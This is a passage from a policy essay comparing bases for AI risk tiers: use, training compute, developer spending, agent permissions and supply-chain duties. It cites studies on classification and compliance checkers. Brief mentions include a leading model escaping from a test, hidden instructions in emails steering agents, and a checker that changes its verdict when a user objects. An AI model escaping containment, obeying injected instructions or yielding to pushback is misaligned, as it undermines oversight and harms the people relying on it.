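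appliedAI Institute for Europe contrasts the 25.4% with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the Commission counted applications, while the institute counted startups, each by its riskiest product. With about four uses per startup, a high-risk share of only 7% of uses would be enough to give 25% of startups at least one, if the risky uses were spread at random. They are probably clustered in certain startups, so the real share is likely higher than 7%, but the two figures may not conflict. The institute also didn't apply the Act's four exceptions, which would lower the share.

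Five language models voted on each use, and two people then reviewed the result. The models' label agreed with the final one for 501 of 559 startups (89.6%). The models missed none of the startups that the reviewers considered high-risk, but wrongly put 49 low-risk ones in that tier. Because the reviewers saw the models' answers first, they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have reached on their own.

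People agree much less when they classify systems separately. In an experiment with the draft Act, 16 specialists each sorted eight systems, four with the help of a decision tree and four without. For the systems whose tier the draft made clear, they gave the right answer 21 times out of 32 without the tree and 23 times with it. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the tree raised agreement from 0.32 to 0.44 for these clear cases but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.09 for the hard ones. One hard case was a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants thought it should be banned because it pushes people past exhaustion, while others thought it helped drivers and was only high-risk. They disagreed about whether the system is good for people, which a decision tree can't settle.

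The sample was small and the law has changed since, but a later study suggests that the final text is also hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a very large company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about EU product safety law. In the 11 observed sessions, people whose systems had many functions, or were still in development, often struggled. Several answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although it asked about the system's intended use. The Commission's paragraph 12 also conflates intended use with possible misuse. The study measured difficulty and confidence but did not measure whether the answers were right.

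Companies that can't afford lawyers may turn to free online checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including the Commission's own. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. One checker, a customized version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Another supplier's questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only police use in public places.

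Better models will remove some of these mistakes, but the checker will still have to rely on what the user tells it, which is the most important problem for use-based tiers. Tao and colleagues found that none of the 12 checkers verified that a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a company could leave out facts or reword its description until it got the tier it wanted.

When a use is fully described, software can already classify it fairly well. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which uses scenarios written for the test, an automated classifier found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more trouble telling the two lightest tiers apart, where the choice of keywords could change the result. That matters less, since both tiers carry few duties.

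Evidence on US agencies is thinner. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reports that their compliance plans varied widely in their approach to high-impact uses, but some of that variation is legitimate because agencies do different work. A better test would ask several agencies, or the authorities of several EU countries, to classify the same 50 descriptions and compare their answers. The Commission could run this test with the EU authorities before it finalizes its guidelines and use their disagreements to find passages that need rewriting.

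### What the alternatives would cover

Three cases from earlier sections show how much the basis for classification matters: the office chatbot that ranks job applicants, the small open model that pays a freight company's invoices, and the leading model that escapes from a test.

| Basis for the tier | Chatbot ranks applicants | Small model pays invoices | Leading model escapes from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
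| Use | Covered, if someone reports the use | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training computation | Only the model's developer has duties | Not covered | Covered, if the rules apply before release |
| Developer's spending | Only the developer has duties | Covered only if a big spender made the model, and then only the developer has duties | Covered |
| Agent's permissions | Not covered, because it only writes text | Covered | Covered only if the rules apply to tests |

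Only classifying by use makes the employer responsible for the applicants, and only classifying by permissions makes the freight company responsible for its bank account. The table omits the fourth alternative, layered duties along the supply chain, because that approach divides duties among companies after some other rule has determined which systems need them.

### Thresholds of computation or capability

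A government can set a threshold on the model itself, as the EU does at 10^25 training operations. In the United States, the best-known proposal was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment also required the computation to have cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write plans for preventing mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

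Caputo (2025) explains the appeal of regulating models rather than uses. Training a leading model takes so much computation that regulators can track who is doing it. They can also estimate roughly what a training run will produce by using "scaling laws", which relate training resources to model performance. The burden falls on a few large developers, which can afford it, and not on users.

The same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan use it to show how training computation can be a misleading measure of a model's ability. The smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming. Models like these also do better when given more time to think, which uses computation after training. A company could also run a hundred small models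 in parallel as a team without any of them reaching the threshold.

Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that training ever larger models on ever more text was coming to an end. Progress in 2026 has put that in doubt, so training computation is still worth watching. But it remains a poor measure of any single model's ability, because better methods can produce a much more capable model with the same computation.

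Counting the operations also requires decisions about what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, runs that fail and restart, and learning that continues after release. A harder case could arise if a model above the threshold finds a design that needs less computation, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. The new model could be more dangerous than the first but subject to fewer duties.

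Regulators could avoid the proxy by testing for dangerous abilities directly. But if finding a danger brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. The EU partly avoids this problem by requiring every provider above its computation threshold to run tests, whatever the results. Dangers may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The US government has gone further without publishing a threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a US advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these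 interventions as licensing in practice. Without published criteria, officials can respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, but developers can't prepare to meet the criteria, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors alike.

### Rules that attach to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. In their example, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

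Some writers compare AI companies to banks. A drugmaker usually can't make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the drug itself. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is like the bank's product, because the developer can replace the model over a weekend.

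This approach covers dangers that don't depend on any one model's properties, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages the safety systems. It would avoid the dispute about whether OpenAI's escaped models were "on the market", since the company would be covered either way. It also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, because a covered developer could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report big decisions in between.

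A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They say less about dangerous models from smaller companies, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" if the ability to help with biological weapons spreads to cheap models. Their proposal also doesn't cover the freight company, which doesn't develop AI.

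US states have begun to legislate along these lines, and three had passed laws about frontier developers' safety frameworks by August 2026, according to ARI. California's 2025 law, SB 53, mixes the two approaches. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such combinations as a sensible intermediate step.

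These laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or current proposal requires the plans to be adequate to the risks, and says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for stricter rules, but its point about the laws is fair. Identifying the right companies is the easier part. A rule that accepts whatever plan a company writes has the same weakness as a tier that accepts whatever purpose a provider states.

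### Tiers by autonomy or permissions

Agents can be sorted by how much they do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs every step, while an observer can only watch and stop the agent. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a developer can give a very capable agent a low level. It also proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work in a given setting.

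Governments have tried both a strict version and a loose one. The Pentagon has senior officials review autonomous weapons, while Canada sorts office agents into four levels that carry no fixed duties.

Levels of autonomy are a poor guide to harm, since an agent that only reschedules meetings can have the highest level. The levels also depend on how people behave. An "approver" who clicks yes to everything is an observer in practice. An official's signature can hide reliance on AI for the same reason.

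Permissions are a firmer basis for risk tiers than use. A government could put an agent in a strict tier if it can spend money, delete records or send messages outside the organization without approval. Whoever installs the agent has to grant these permissions, so the settings record them. Software could therefore sort the Pentagon's hundreds of thousands of agents overnight, without asking anyone what they are for. An agent's tier would also change as soon as a new tool changed its risk, whereas under a use-based scheme somebody has to notice the change.

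Some permissions are too broad to separate low-risk actions from high-risk ones. If an employee is logged in to the bank, an agent with permission to control the web browser can read the news or empty the account. Classifying by permissions also overlooks harm that comes from advice. The chatbot that ranks job applicants needs permission only to read what the manager pastes in, but seven people can still lose out on a job because of its ranking.

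### Layered duties along the supply chain

A government can give each company the duties it is able to carry out, rather than look for the one right thing to classify. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed this for agents in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report on how the EU AI Act applies to them. Under its proposal, the model's provider builds the basic safeguards, the company that turns the model into an agent adapts them to its product, and the organization that uses the agent applies them in daily work. For example, the provider might train the model to resist hidden instructions in emails, the agent's builder might cap payments, and a freight company using the agent might decide which suppliers it can pay.

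The EU already has part of this in its rules on model documentation and on written agreements with suppliers. How well these rules work depends on what information reaches the next company. appliedAI Institute for Europe counted 111 generative AI startups in its sample, 14 of them high-risk, and warns that their ability to comply will depend heavily on how much model providers share. Most of those providers are outside the EU. A startup with ten employees has little power to make a large American developer explain its training data, and if it uses an open model that anyone can download, there may be no contract at all.

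Every company in the chain can also assume that another one has handled a problem. The model's provider tests for cyberattacks, the agent's builder relies on those tests, and the customer relies on the builder, but nobody tests what happens when the agent reads a fraudulent invoice. A law can reduce this risk by naming one company that must test the complete system. Usually that has to be the customer or whoever installs the agent, because only they know which accounts and files it can reach, though they are often the least equipped to test it.
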